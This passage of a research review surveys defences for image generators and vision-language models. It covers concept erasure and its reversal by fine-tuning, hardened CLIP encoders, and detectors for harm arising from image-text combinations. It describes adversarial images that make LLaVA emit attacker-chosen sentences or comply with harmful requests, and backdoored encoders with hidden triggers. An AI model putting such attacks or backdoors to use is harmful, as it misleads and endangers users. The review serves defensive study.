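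The denoiser can still learn to respond differently to the same vectors, and a fine-tuned denoiser counts as a new backbone under TEA's bound on risk. The closest evidence is a transfer test by Zhang and colleagues, whose edited encoder worked much less well in the heavily customised DreamShaper than in Stable Diffusion 1.5. But users had customised DreamShaper before it received the edited encoder. A builder who starts from an edited generator would train the denoiser on the edited vectors from the beginning, which could work better or worse.

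UCE provides another hint because it changes the cross-attention weights, which are the first in the denoiser to process the text vectors and so about as close to the encoder as a denoiser edit can get. It held up well for celebrities, whose names tie them to particular words, but less well for nudity, which prompts can express in many ways. In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024), 300 steps of harmless fine-tuning raised the share of nude pictures after UCE from 16.90 to 26.76 per cent.

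If fine-tuning includes the text encoder, an edit there is no longer protected by being frozen, and it may not be hard to undo. TEA makes only two passes over its prompt pairs in batches of 32, or about 16 weight updates in Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder. Yuan and colleagues found that shorter erasure in the denoiser was usually easier to reverse. Farashah and colleagues describe resistance to relearning as an open problem. A builder could quickly rerun TEA after fine-tuning, but the supplier can't ensure that every builder does.

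Researchers have begun to treat whether an erasure survives fine-tuning as a separate requirement, which *Erased but Recoverable* (November 2026) calls erasure persistence. The paper lists AdvUnlearn, whose best version edits the text encoder, among methods designed for effective erasure and good image quality. It says work on such methods has paid limited attention to what happens after further training.

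### Training for safety after fine-tuning

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, suggest that the trouble lies in what erasure methods optimise. These methods look for weights at which the model is safe, but they ignore the nearby weights that fine-tuning is likely to reach. The researchers found that even entirely harmless training data could bring a model's harmful output close to its level before the erasure. Their own method, ResAlign, minimises

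L_harm(θ) + α R(θ) + β [L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ)]

where θ stands for the released weights and θ_FT for the weights after simulated fine-tuning. L_harm falls as the model gets worse at drawing harmful pictures, and R penalises changes to harmless ones. The bracket is the amount of harmful ability that fine-tuning gives back. If β is 1, the two L_harm(θ) terms cancel, and the only safety that counts is safety after fine-tuning.

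To minimise this, ResAlign has to work out how a change in θ would alter θ_FT. Tracing the effect through every fine-tuning step would need too much memory. The method instead treats fine-tuning as a compromise between fitting the new pictures and staying near the starting weights:

θ_FT = the θ′ that minimises L_FT(θ′) + ½ ‖θ′ − θ‖²

In an example model with one weight, the weight starts at 0 and the loss on the new pictures is ½(θ′ − 4)². Fine-tuning then ends at 2, halfway between 0 and 4. Starting at 1 would move the end point to 2.5, so changing the start by one unit changes the end by half a unit. ResAlign can calculate this ratio from the end point alone, without replaying the fine-tuning steps.

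Li and colleagues repeat the simulation with different datasets, fine-tuning methods and settings so that the protection does not depend on one combination. They report that ResAlign keeps models safer than earlier methods do across a wide range of fine-tuning, even when some of the new data is harmful.

Meta-unlearning, the method of Gao and colleagues, also simulates fine-tuning, but it is designed to damage the model if someone tries to restore the concept. They argue that nudity is easy to relearn partly because the model still knows related harmless concepts, such as skin. They therefore adjust the weights during erasure so that later training on nude pictures would damage those concepts. In one example, a single step of such training left the model unable to draw a recognisable human for the prompt "woman", and picture quality stayed fairly low as training went on. Harmless fine-tuning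 did not cause this damage.

The next table gives the share of nude pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after 300 steps of harmless fine-tuning. The unedited model's rate was 97.18 per cent. RECE extends UCE by repeatedly searching for inputs that still bring the concept back and erasing those too.

| Erasure method | On its own | With meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.34% → 14.79% | 0.00% → 4.23% |
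| SDD | 1.41% → 18.31% | 0.00% → 7.75% |
| UCE | 16.90% → 26.76% | 1.41% → 4.23% |
| RECE | 4.93% → 7.75% | 4.23% → 5.63% |

The concept returns much less here than in most of the tests in *Unstable Unlearning*, even without the defence. Shorter training is one likely reason. The choice of training pictures may also matter, since Suriyakumar and colleagues restored erased celebrities by training on other celebrities. Fine-tuning a generator to draw people is therefore probably riskier than fine-tuning it to draw furniture.

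Meta-unlearning helped less against deliberate retraining. After 300 steps on a varied set of nude pictures, models treated with the four methods produced nudity in 13 to 49 per cent of pictures with meta-unlearning and in 23 to 54 per cent without it. It also did almost nothing against adversarial prompts, which had a success rate of 62.68 per cent against RECE with meta-unlearning and 64.79 per cent without. Resistance to retraining and resistance to adversarial prompts are separate properties, so a supplier has to test for both.

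### Replacing the concept or scrambling it

Yuan and colleagues have a different explanation for why fine-tuning reverses erasure. Erasure moves the weights away from a point where training had converged, but its objective doesn't give them a new point to converge to, and the loss term that protects harmless images keeps them close to the old one. Further training can then move them back.

DiMUM trains the model to draw an alternative in place of the erased concept. It pairs prompts for the concept with pictures of the alternative and trains on these pairs with the generator's ordinary loss. In the Van Gogh test, the model learned to respond to requests for his style with abstract paintings. The table shows the highest share of test pictures classified as Van Gogh during 10,000 steps of later training on other styles. A picture counted if his style was among the classifier's top three guesses.

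| Method | 1,000 steps of erasure | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| ESD | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| SalUn | 78% | 39% | 9% |
| SHS | 60% | 35% | 12% |
| DiMUM | 17% | 2% | 1% |

DiMUM's advantage is largest when the erasure is short. SalUn and SHS become much more durable with 5,000 steps of erasure, but that is a quarter as long as the training that taught the model these styles. DiMUM's pictures were also worse at 5,000 steps, with an FID of 48.07 against 41.00 for SalUn. At 2,000 steps, DiMUM was more durable than SalUn and its FID was no worse.

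The word "irreversible" in the paper's title is slightly too strong. After 20,000 steps of DiMUM were used to erase cats from a small generator trained on ten kinds of object, further training on the other nine kinds brought cats back in up to 25.2 per cent of pictures. Doubling the length of the erasure reduced this to below 6 per cent.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can stop drawing a concept while its internal activations still carry information about it that later training can use. Their method, *GIFT*, therefore trains the denoiser's activations for the unwanted concept to resemble random noise, and also makes the final noise estimate worse. It alternates these updates with ordinary training on safe pictures.

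When researchers fine-tuned the protected models on the unwanted concepts, a model edited with ESD recovered Van Gogh's style within 100 steps, while GIFT blocked it for about 600. After that, the GIFT model began to copy individual training pictures but could not apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. A model protected with IMMA, an earlier defence, produced noise throughout, but IMMA also made it much worse at drawing and learning safe concepts.

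In the nudity test, Abdalla and colleagues trained the GIFT model for another 1,000 steps on a harmless prompt about a barn and mountains. This improved its safe pictures and made nudity harder to restore, so harmless training does not always weaken a safety edit. They leave explaining this result to future work.

GIFT needs representative pictures of each concept it is meant to block. Abdalla and colleagues protected each model against only one concept at a time, and they warn that safe pictures may come out worse when they resemble the unwanted ones. A supplier that wants to block nudity, violence and a hundred celebrities in the same generator would need a version of GIFT that the team has not yet built.

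## Replacing the vision encoder of vision-language models with a hardened one

Researchers have edited the encoders of vision-language models to preserve what their vectors record about a picture when someone tampers with it. A hardened encoder gives a slightly altered picture almost the same vector as the original. This aim is nearly the opposite of concept erasure, which tries to remove information from a model. If the hardened encoder's vectors for ordinary pictures also stay close to the original encoder's, a builder can swap it into a finished product without retraining anything else.

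### One encoder in two products

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and text into vectors. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. The training raised the cosine similarity between each picture's vector and its caption's vector, and lowered it for mismatched pairs. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) CLIP can therefore classify pictures with no further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. To tell dogs from cats, a program encodes "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat" and chooses the caption whose vector is more similar to the picture's.

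LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open vision-language models, use only the image encoder, which their developers kept frozen during training. LLaVA passes the encoder's vectors through a projector into the language model Vicuna. OpenFlamingo connects them to a different language model, MPT, through cross-attention layers. The encoder is the only trained component the two systems share.

That is enough for one altered picture to mislead both. A digital picture stores each pixel's red, green and blue as values from 0 to 255. Schlarmann and colleagues used a program to search for the most damaging changes that shifted each value by at most 2 or 4 levels. They judge a change of 2 to be invisible and a change of 4 to be noticeable only on close inspection.

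CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people (higher is better, and good systems can exceed 100). LLaVA's CIDEr score fell from 115.5 on unaltered pictures to 25.5 on pictures altered to mislead OpenFlamingo. Pictures altered to mislead LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. An attacker may therefore be able to mislead a closed product without access to it if the product uses a public encoder.

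### Hardening the encoder without moving its vectors

The usual remedy is adversarial training, which AdvUnlearn applied to prompts and which is applied here to pictures. TeCoA, a method from 2023, uses CLIP as a zero-shot classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trains its image encoder so that altered pictures still match the right class name.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with using a TeCoA-trained encoder in other products. TeCoA uses only the names of ImageNet's classes as text, so training can distort how images relate to all other text. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same cosine similarity to any text vector, but if the encoder's output changes from the first to the second, a projector trained on the first gets an input twice as large.

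Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. Its loss for a picture x is

L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z within ε of x

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the encoder in training and ε is the limit on the change to each colour value. The program looks for the altered picture z whose new vector lies furthest from x's original vector, and training then reduces that distance. The unaltered picture is also a candidate for z, since a change of zero is within the limit. If the search finds the worst alteration, a loss of 0.04 means that the new vectors for x and every permitted alteration of it lie within 0.2 of x's original vector. In practice, the search may miss the worst alteration, so the true maximum distance can be larger than the measured one.

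Keeping the vectors in place also limits the damage to zero-shot classification. The paper proves that the cosine similarity between a picture and any text changes by at most twice the distance the picture's vector has moved, divided by the length of the old or new vector, whichever is longer. If the longer vector has length 10 and the vector has moved by 0.5, the similarity changes by at most 0.1. That could still change the predicted class when two classes have close scores.

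Like SigLIP 2, CLIP produces a vector for each square patch of a picture as well as a summary vector. FARE's loss covers only the summary vector, while LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the patch vectors. This leaves a gap in the argument for swapping the encoder into LLaVA, so the evidence that the swap works is the measured performance of the finished systems. Schlarmann and colleagues found that including the patch vectors in training took more memory without improving the results.

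FARE makes two passes over ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million pictures, with ten search steps for each picture, which takes about 0.2 per cent of the compute used to train CLIP. It has two versions, called FARE-2 and FARE-4 here after the largest change, in levels, that each was trained to withstand. Replacing LLaVA's original encoder with FARE-2, and changing nothing else, lowered its caption score on ordinary pictures from 115.5 to 109.9. The equivalent TeCoA encoder lowered it to 98.4.

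### What the swap stops

In the most worrying attack, a third party alters a picture so that the assistant shows an unsuspecting user a sentence the attacker chose, such as advice to sell shares or a link to a fraudulent website. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six such sentences on 25 pictures each. With the original encoder, LLaVA produced the attacker's exact sentence in all 150 cases, even when the attack could change each colour value by only 2 levels. With FARE-4, it did so in none of them, even at 4 levels. With FARE-2, it did so in 3 cases at 4 levels.

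This is good evidence, since the attack ran for 10,000 steps and the researchers show that a 500-step attack succeeds much less often. But zero successes out of 150 is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2 per cent. Stronger attacks of this kind, allowed changes of 8 levels, again succeeded in most cases against LLaVA with FARE-4 in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026).

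Stopping the model from producing the attacker's sentence also doesn't ensure a correct caption. When an attacker wanted only to spoil the caption and could change pixel values by up to 4 levels, LLaVA with FARE-4 scored 40.9, compared with 102.4 on unaltered pictures. With the original encoder, it scored 3.1 under the same attack. FARE-2 was tested on pictures altered using a system with the original encoder. LLaVA scored 115.9 on these and OpenFlamingo 78.0, about the same as on unaltered pictures.

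Replacing the encoder does much less against a user who simply asks for something harmful. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests, first with an unaltered picture and then with pictures altered to make it comply.

| Largest change to a colour value | Harmful answers, original CLIP | Harmful answers, FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| 16 levels | 24 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
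| 32 levels | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| 64 levels | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

The hardened encoder removes most of the extra compliance with harmful requests that an attacker gains by altering the picture. It doesn't reduce the compliance that existed before the attack, because that comes from the language model, which the swap doesn't change. It is also unlikely to stop requests that become harmful only when an innocent picture is combined with innocent text.

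Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overstate the protection. Malik and colleagues later used about 1,200 prompts designed to elicit toxic text. With changes of up to 16 levels, FARE-4 cut toxic answers from 573 to 274. But with changes of up to 128 levels, which anyone would notice, the model gave 626 toxic answers with FARE-4 and 541 with the original encoder.

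### What other products lose

If a supplier replaced its shared encoder with FARE, every product built on that encoder would change, including products that nobody is likely to attack. The next table shows zero-shot accuracy on unaltered images.

| Test | Original CLIP | FARE-2 | FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 74.9% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| Caltech (everyday objects) | 83.3% | 84.8% | 84.7% |
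| Car models | 77.9% | 70.5% | 63.8% |
| Flower species | 79.2% | 70.6% | 58.1% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6% | 25.4% | 18.3% |
| Average of 13 tests, without ImageNet | 73.1% | 67.0% | 61.1% |

FARE-2 barely lowers CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, but it makes CLIP nearly useless for classifying land from satellite images in EuroSAT. That dataset has ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The loss is easy to miss in the average across datasets, which falls by only six points, almost half of them due to EuroSAT. A supplier that tested only everyday photographs would conclude that FARE-2 was harmless.

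One possible explanation is that FARE trains on ImageNet, so its training doesn't stop the vectors of satellite images from shifting. But *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, by Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), suggests that more varied training pictures don't solve the problem. They hardened a smaller CLIP encoder on a million pictures and captions from the web, and its accuracy on EuroSAT fell from 38.3 to 23.8 per cent. It fell to between 24.4 and 30.0 per cent with the four earlier methods they tested, all of which trained on ImageNet.

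These tests compare pictures with text. A company that classifies land use would probably train its own classifier head instead. That might recover some of the lost accuracy if the new vectors still distinguish forests from pasture but no longer match the words, though neither paper tests this.

Hardening the encoder can also make a model more sensitive to bad weather. Malik and colleagues applied artificial fog to pictures at five levels of severity. Between the lightest and the heaviest fog, LLaVA's caption score fell by 14 per cent with the original encoder and by 84 per cent with FARE-4. For loss of contrast, the figures were 31 and 94 per cent. Fog and low contrast change many pixels by far more than 4 levels, so training against tiny changes gives no reason to expect protection, but it is striking that the hardened encoder does so much worse than the original. A builder whose cameras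 work outdoors might reasonably prefer the original encoder, even though it is easier to attack.

A supplier can publish the hardened encoder alongside the old one instead of forcing this choice on everyone. Each product builder can then decide whether to use it, but a builder who does nothing remains unprotected.

### Training the system around a robust encoder

FARE's main convenience comes from keeping the new vectors close to the old ones, but Malik and colleagues argue that this requirement also limits how robust the encoder can become. They gave up compatibility and trained LLaVA afresh with encoders that had undergone adversarial training on a much larger scale. The best comparison is with AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as CLIP's encoder but was trained adversarially throughout its pretraining on pictures and captions from the web.

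LLaVA's training has two stages. The first trains the projector, and the second trains the projector and the language model to follow instructions about pictures. The table shows average CIDEr scores on two captioning tests. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels and made several attempts at each picture.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Ordinary pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 |
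| FARE-4 | 87.6 | 13.0 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 |

AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE-4 by more than 28 points under attack and also does better on ordinary pictures. On question answering, it was 11.7 percentage points more accurate under attack. It withstood attempts at 8 levels to make LLaVA repeat a chosen sentence, where FARE-4 had failed. It shares some of FARE's weaknesses, as its caption scores still fell by 61 per cent in fog and by 95 per cent with loss of contrast.

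Most of the 28-point gain seems to come from AdvXLCLIP-L's original training rather than from retraining LLaVA. Malik and colleagues also fully retrained LLaVA's language model around FARE-4, and the resulting model's two captioning scores under the same attack averaged only 13.6. A builder still has to retrain the rest of the system to use AdvXLCLIP-L because the existing projector doesn't fit its vectors.

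It is also unclear how much the compatibility requirement itself reduces robustness. The ImageNet-only encoder in the table did not have to meet that requirement and did worse than FARE-4, but it was also a smaller model. AdvXLCLIP-L differs from FARE-4 in the amount and kind of training data as well as in compatibility, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of compatibility. The study included no encoder that was hardened at web scale while keeping its vectors close to the original encoder's.

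Xing and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether keeping a hardened encoder close to the original weakens its resistance to attacks. In their tests on 14 sets of pictures, FARE, which stays close to the original CLIP, kept the most accuracy on ordinary pictures (59.5 per cent, against 62.0 for CLIP itself) but had the lowest average under attack of any hardened encoder, at 22.1 per cent. TeCoA scored 51.4 and 33.0 per cent. But when Xing and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original vectors to their own method, accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 54.3 to 57.5 per cent and accuracy under the toughest attack stayed at 35 per cent. A moderate penalty may therefore do little to weaken resistance to attacks, at least in classification.

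Their results also show that measured accuracy depends heavily on the attack used in the test. TGA-ZSR, one of the earlier methods, kept 37.9 per cent accuracy under a common attack but 0.07 per cent under a stronger one called AutoAttack.

Malik and colleagues next tried adversarial training on LLaVA itself. They altered pictures to mislead the whole system, then trained the projector and language model on them while keeping the encoder frozen. With AdvXLCLIP-L, this training raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9 to 30.2 per cent. The caption score on ordinary pictures fell from 96.1 to 92.1.

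The same training made the model worse when it started from the original CLIP encoder. The caption score on ordinary pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8. Under the strongest attack the score was already close to zero, but under a weaker attack with changes of 4 levels it fell from 9.6 to 3.3. Malik and colleagues suggest that the training disrupted the link between pictures and language because the visual vectors were so fragile. This is plausible, because if a tiny alteration gives a picture of a street the vector of an unrelated scene, training the language model to answer "a street" teaches it to disregard what the vectors normally mean.

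Letting the adversarial training of LLaVA update the robust encoder didn't help either. The caption score under the strongest attack was 35.1, compared with 43.5 when the encoder stayed frozen and 41.6 without adversarial training. As with erased concepts in image generators, later training can undo a property that a supplier built in, and here it did so even though it was meant to strengthen that property. A builder who uses a robust encoder should probably leave it frozen.

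Retraining takes much more work than a swap, because every assistant that adopts AdvXLCLIP-L needs a new projector and probably a retrained language model. Malik and colleagues offer a quick test of whether an encoder is worth that effort. They fit a single matrix that maps the encoder's vectors onto CLIP's, then measure zero-shot accuracy under attack. The encoders that did well in this test were also the ones that worked well in LLaVA.

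### Faults that spread through a shared encoder

Malik and colleagues also confirmed that the encoder largely determines which vision-language models an altered picture can mislead. They built several versions of LLaVA with the same language model and different encoders. Pictures altered to attack the version with the original CLIP encoder cut that version's caption score to 3.0, but the FARE-4 version scored 117.4 on the same pictures, about as well as on unaltered ones. If the shared language model were the weak point, the FARE-4 version's score would have dropped too.

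The protection was weaker in the other direction, where pictures altered by 8 levels to attack the FARE-4 version cut the score of the version with the original encoder from 126.5 to 44.9. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that pictures altered to attack the vision encoder alone degraded captioning by 94.5 per cent and question answering by 75.7 per cent, and that pictures made against hardened encoders transferred to more systems. Publishing a hardened encoder therefore protects the products that adopt it but may help attackers target those that don't.

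A fault in the encoder's weights is present in every product from the start, whereas an altered picture has to reach each product separately. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) showed in *BadEncoder* that an attacker can give an encoder a backdoor, a hidden fault that stays inactive until the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. The tampered encoder gives any picture with the patch a vector like that of a class the attacker has chosen, such as "stop sign". If a company then trains a traffic-sign classifier on the encoder, the classifier labels anything with the patch a stop sign.

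The attacker doesn't need access to the company's data or any part of its training. In one test, Jia and colleagues tampered with an encoder pretrained on CIFAR10, a set of small everyday photographs, and then trained a traffic-sign classifier on it in the ordinary way. The trigger worked in 99 per cent of attempts. They also planted faults in encoders released by Google and OpenAI, including CLIP. One encoder can carry triggers for several products.

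Ordinary testing would probably miss the fault, because the tampered encoder, like FARE, keeps the vectors of normal pictures close to the original ones. In most cases the classifiers lost no more than one percentage point of accuracy. This closeness, which lets a supplier distribute a repair without disturbing its customers, also lets an attacker distribute a fault unnoticed.

The attack works only if the company gets its encoder from an untrustworthy source. That source could be the original supplier, or someone who downloads a sound encoder, tampers with it and publishes it as a convenient copy.

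### Repairing the encoder or the head

Retraining the head is quick and needs nobody's permission, but it is unlikely to fix such a fault. The builder's training pictures don't contain the trigger, so they provide no signal for correcting the head's response to it. Even a builder who knew the trigger would struggle, because the head receives almost the same vector for a tampered picture as for a real stop sign.

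Jia and colleagues tested three existing defences. Neural Cleanse and MNTD check a finished classifier for a backdoor, but neither detected one in the affected classifiers. An extended version of MNTD that examined the encoder itself had low accuracy. PatchGuard offers a mathematical guarantee against patches in a picture, but the guarantee was too weak to be useful here.

The more reliable repair is to replace the tampered encoder with a copy of the original from a trusted source. Heads trained on the tampered encoder should mostly work with the replacement, because the two produce similar vectors for ordinary pictures, though the builder would need to test them. Hardening the tampered encoder with FARE may not be an adequate substitute. FARE trains against tiny changes spread over the whole picture, while a trigger can be a patch that changes a few pixels completely. FARE would also take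 its reference vectors from the tampered encoder.

The evidence also favours hardening the encoder first when an image's pixel values have been changed by only a few levels. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, replacing the encoder produced most of the improvement. Adversarially training the later components failed when the encoder was fragile and helped only once it was robust.

Adding a robust encoder beside the fragile one doesn't work either, because an attacker can still reach the language model through the fragile one. Some vision-language models combine two encoders to perceive more detail, and a builder might hope that adding a hardened encoder would compensate for the old one. Malik and colleagues tested this by pairing the original CLIP encoder with AdvXL-G, a large robust encoder. Under an attack with changes of 8 levels, LLaVA's caption score was 75.6 with AdvXL-G alone, 8.4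 with CLIP alone and 10.9 with both.

A builder who cannot replace the encoder has one easy option left, which is to add random noise to each picture before it enters the pipeline. Malik and colleagues found that, under attack, this raised the scores of LLaVA with its original encoder from near zero to levels comparable with hardened systems, with little loss on ordinary pictures. It worked because the attacked pictures' vectors were unstable, and the noise moved them back towards those of the original pictures. The defence still worked when the attacker prepared for noise, but Malik and colleagues warn that it doesn't extend to attackers who know every detail of the system and adapt to it. They present it as a practical defence for cases where the attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know how the user processes each picture before the model receives it.

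## Harm that appears only when image and text are combined

A hardened encoder does not protect against requests in which a genuine, harmless picture and a harmless question are dangerous only in combination.

Suppose a walker photographs a fork in a path, with the left branch under floodwater, and asks an assistant, "Can I take the left path?" The photograph and the question are each harmless, but the answer "yes" is dangerous. If the walker asks about the right path instead, "yes" is fine. The image encoder produces the same vectors in both cases because it never receives the question, so a safety check that uses only those vectors must make the same decision both times and will be wrong in one of them.

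Adding a separate text filter doesn't solve this. Suppose the product gives each picture a risk score a and each sentence a risk score b, and refuses when a + b exceeds a threshold t. Let L be the photograph with the left branch flooded, and R another with the right branch flooded. To refuse both dangerous requests, the product needs

a(L) + b(left) > t and a(R) + b(right) > t

To answer both harmless ones, it needs

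a(L) + b(right) ≤ t and a(R) + b(left) ≤ t

The two dangerous requests' scores must add up to more than 2t, and the two harmless requests' scores to at most 2t. Both totals contain the same four scores, so no choice of scores can meet both conditions. Some part of the pipeline therefore has to process the picture and the sentence together. In LLaVA and similar systems, the language model does this, but the encoder still has to record which branch is flooded.

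### Where the safety verdict forms

When an assistant gets such a request wrong, the encoder may have missed the hazard or the language model may have failed to use it. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) investigates which happened, using pairs of closely matched requests in which one is safe and the other is not. In 60 pairs, the question stays the same and the pictures differ only in a small region, such as a traffic light that is green in one and red in the other. In another 57 pairs, the picture stays the same and the questions differ by one word, such as whether it is safe to stand "behind" or "beyond" a railing at a cliff edge. Three open models (Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B) had to answer "Yes" if the combination of picture and question was safe and "No" if it wasn't.

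The three models usually identified the hazard. When asked a plain question such as "Is the traffic light red?", they answered correctly for both pictures in 48 to 51 of the 60 pairs, but they gave the right safety verdict on both in only 15 to 28. The models judged an unsafe picture safe 78 times in total, and in 61 of those cases the model answered the plain question about that picture correctly. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, but in 54 of the 78 cases the model answered the plain question correctly for both pictures in the pair.

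To trace the verdict, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used activation patching. A language model keeps an internal vector for every token, including the tokens that represent the picture, and updates it at each layer. Patching copies some of these vectors from the run on the safe input into the run on the unsafe one, then measures how far the verdict moves:

recovery = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

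Each P is the probability the model assigns to "safe". If P is 0.9 for the green light, 0.1 for the red light and 0.7 for the red light after patching, recovery is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so the copied vectors carry much of the information that determines the verdict. The table gives the results for the picture pairs that each model classified correctly.

| Vectors copied | Layers of the language model | Average recovery |
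|---|---|---|
| The edited region of the picture | Early | 0.34–0.57 |
| The whole picture | Early | 0.79–0.90 |
| The text after the picture | Middle | 0.59–0.94 at its peak |
| The last token before the answer | From 54–70% of the way through | 0.91–0.96 |

The text after the picture is identical in both runs, so its vectors can differ only if the model has moved information from the picture into them. When the researchers blocked that transfer across a few layers at the most important depth, 24 to 56 per cent of the gap between the two verdicts remained. When they instead blocked direct transfer from the picture to the last token, at least 92 per cent remained. Information about the hazard therefore reaches the verdict mainly through the text's vectors.

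Information about missed hazards gets lost in this transfer from image to text. When a model recognised a hazard but still called the request safe, the vectors for the edited image region had shifted as far as they did in correctly judged cases, but the vectors for the text had shifted only 9 to 20 per cent as far. When the model was asked the plain question about the same picture, the text vectors shifted 75 to 85 per cent as far. The encoder had passed on the information but the language model used it only for the plain question, so a better encoder would not have prevented most of these failures.

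The researchers then tried a repair at that point. They identified the 10% of image tokens that would move the text's vectors most towards "unsafe" and multiplied the text's attention to those tokens by 32. This recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards and raised the number of correctly judged pairs from 66 to 93 out of 180. Cruder alternatives, such as shifting the decision threshold or pushing every verdict towards "unsafe", recovered at most 18 hazards.

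The repair needs no training, but only someone who can change the model's internal calculations can apply it. The test set is small and covers yes-or-no verdicts, not ordinary conversation. On MSSBench, a separate benchmark of situations that become unsafe only in context, the repair raised the number of correct pairs out of 600 from 107 to 137, 72 to 187 and 191 to 290 for the three models, so even the best model still got more than half the pairs wrong.

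### Reading the router's signals

*Reading, Not Manipulating* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared several safety measures in two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Kimi-VL-A3B. In these models, many layers contain a large number of small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only those with the highest scores run. The study sorted the requests by which part was unsafe.

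A safety prompt instructed the model to check the request before answering. Expert steering raised the router's scores for experts associated with refusals. Fine-tuning trained the model on safe answers. For the prompt and fine-tuning, the table shows the versions that covered picture and text together. For steering, it shows the stronger of two settings. Each cell gives the percentage for Qwen3-VL, then for Kimi-VL. The last three columns are attack success rates.

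| Measure | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe only in combination | Unsafe text, harmless picture | Unsafe picture, harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 / 3.0 | 50.5 / 97.0 | 15.0 / 74.0 | 84.5 / 93.0 |
| Safety prompt | 4.5 / 1.0 | 24.5 / 92.0 | 10.5 / 63.0 | 71.5 / 94.5 |
| Expert steering | 3.0 / 1.5 | 45.0 / 96.0 | 14.5 / 73.0 | 83.5 / 96.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.0 / 28.5 | 49.0 / 32.5 | 17.0 / 10.5 | 84.5 / 45.5 |
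| Router detector | 5.5 / 12.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 14.5 / 13.5 |

Without added safeguards, Qwen3-VL failed on 15 per cent of requests with unsafe text but on 84.5 per cent of those with an unsafe picture. *VLM-Guard* (2025) attributes gaps like this one to the addition of vision, which blurs the clear distinction language models make internally between harmful and harmless text. Telling Qwen3-VL to check the picture alone reduced its failure rate on unsafe pictures to 50 per cent, but it then refused 56.5 per cent of harmless requests.

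The detector in the last row leaves the model as it is. Once the model has processed the request, and before it writes anything, the detector collects the router's scores for the last token at every layer into one long list x. It then computes

p(unsafe) = σ(w · x + b)

where w and b are trained numbers and σ converts the result into a probability. If p is at least 0.4, the product sends a fixed refusal. For Qwen3-VL the detector has only 6,145 trained numbers.

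The same router scores worked well for detection but poorly for steering. Yang and colleagues found that the experts they steered hardly overlapped with those the detector used, and that the useful information was spread across many experts and layers. The information isn't unique to routers, since a similar classifier using the model's ordinary internal vectors had an overall error of 5.3 per cent, against 4.4 per cent for the router detector. Models without routers could therefore probably use the same approach.

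The detector depends heavily on training examples of each kind of risk. When Yang and colleagues left harmless-looking combinations out of its training data, its failure rate on them rose from 2 to 32 per cent. When they left out unsafe pictures with harmless text, the failure rate on those rose from 14.5 to 83.4 per cent, about the same as with no detector. A builder could not count on it to catch a type of combination missing from its training data.

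It also blocked every unsafe request from two outside benchmarks, MISHard and MM-SafetyBench, but those samples contained no harmless requests, so they don't measure over-refusal. On ordinary questions about pictures, accuracy fell from 43 to 41.5 per cent for Qwen3-VL and from 43 to 37 per cent for Kimi-VL. The perfect score on MM-SafetyBench is also weak evidence that it can block harm that appears only when image and text are combined. *VLSBench* (2024) shows that simple safety training on text alone does well on several popular picture-and-text benchmarks, including MM-SafetyBench, because the harm is often clear from the written request.

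### Intervening at chosen tokens or all the time

*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer as the model writes it, whereas a detector that reads only the request has to decide before the answer exists. At each token, a small classifier reads the language model's last internal vector and estimates the probability that the answer is about to become unsafe. If this probability exceeds 0.8, SafeRI switches on a LoRA adapter for the next eight tokens, and the count restarts each time the threshold is exceeded again. While the adapter is off, the model chooses its next token exactly as the frozen original would.

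Ma and colleagues trained the classifier to recognise the point just before an answer turns harmful. They separately trained the adapter to continue from that point with a short change of course, such as "I should stop here", followed by a safe reply. They then compared SafeRI with the same adapter left on all the time. These are the scores for Qwen3.5-9B, where higher is better.

| Setting | Average of five safety tests | MSSBench (combined harm) | XSTest (includes needless refusals) | Average of three general tests |
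|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.56 | 52.33 | 90.50 | 67.85 |
| SafeRI | 88.88 | 56.92 | 90.50 | 67.64 |
| Adapter always on | 89.41 | 66.12 | 81.33 | 60.44 |

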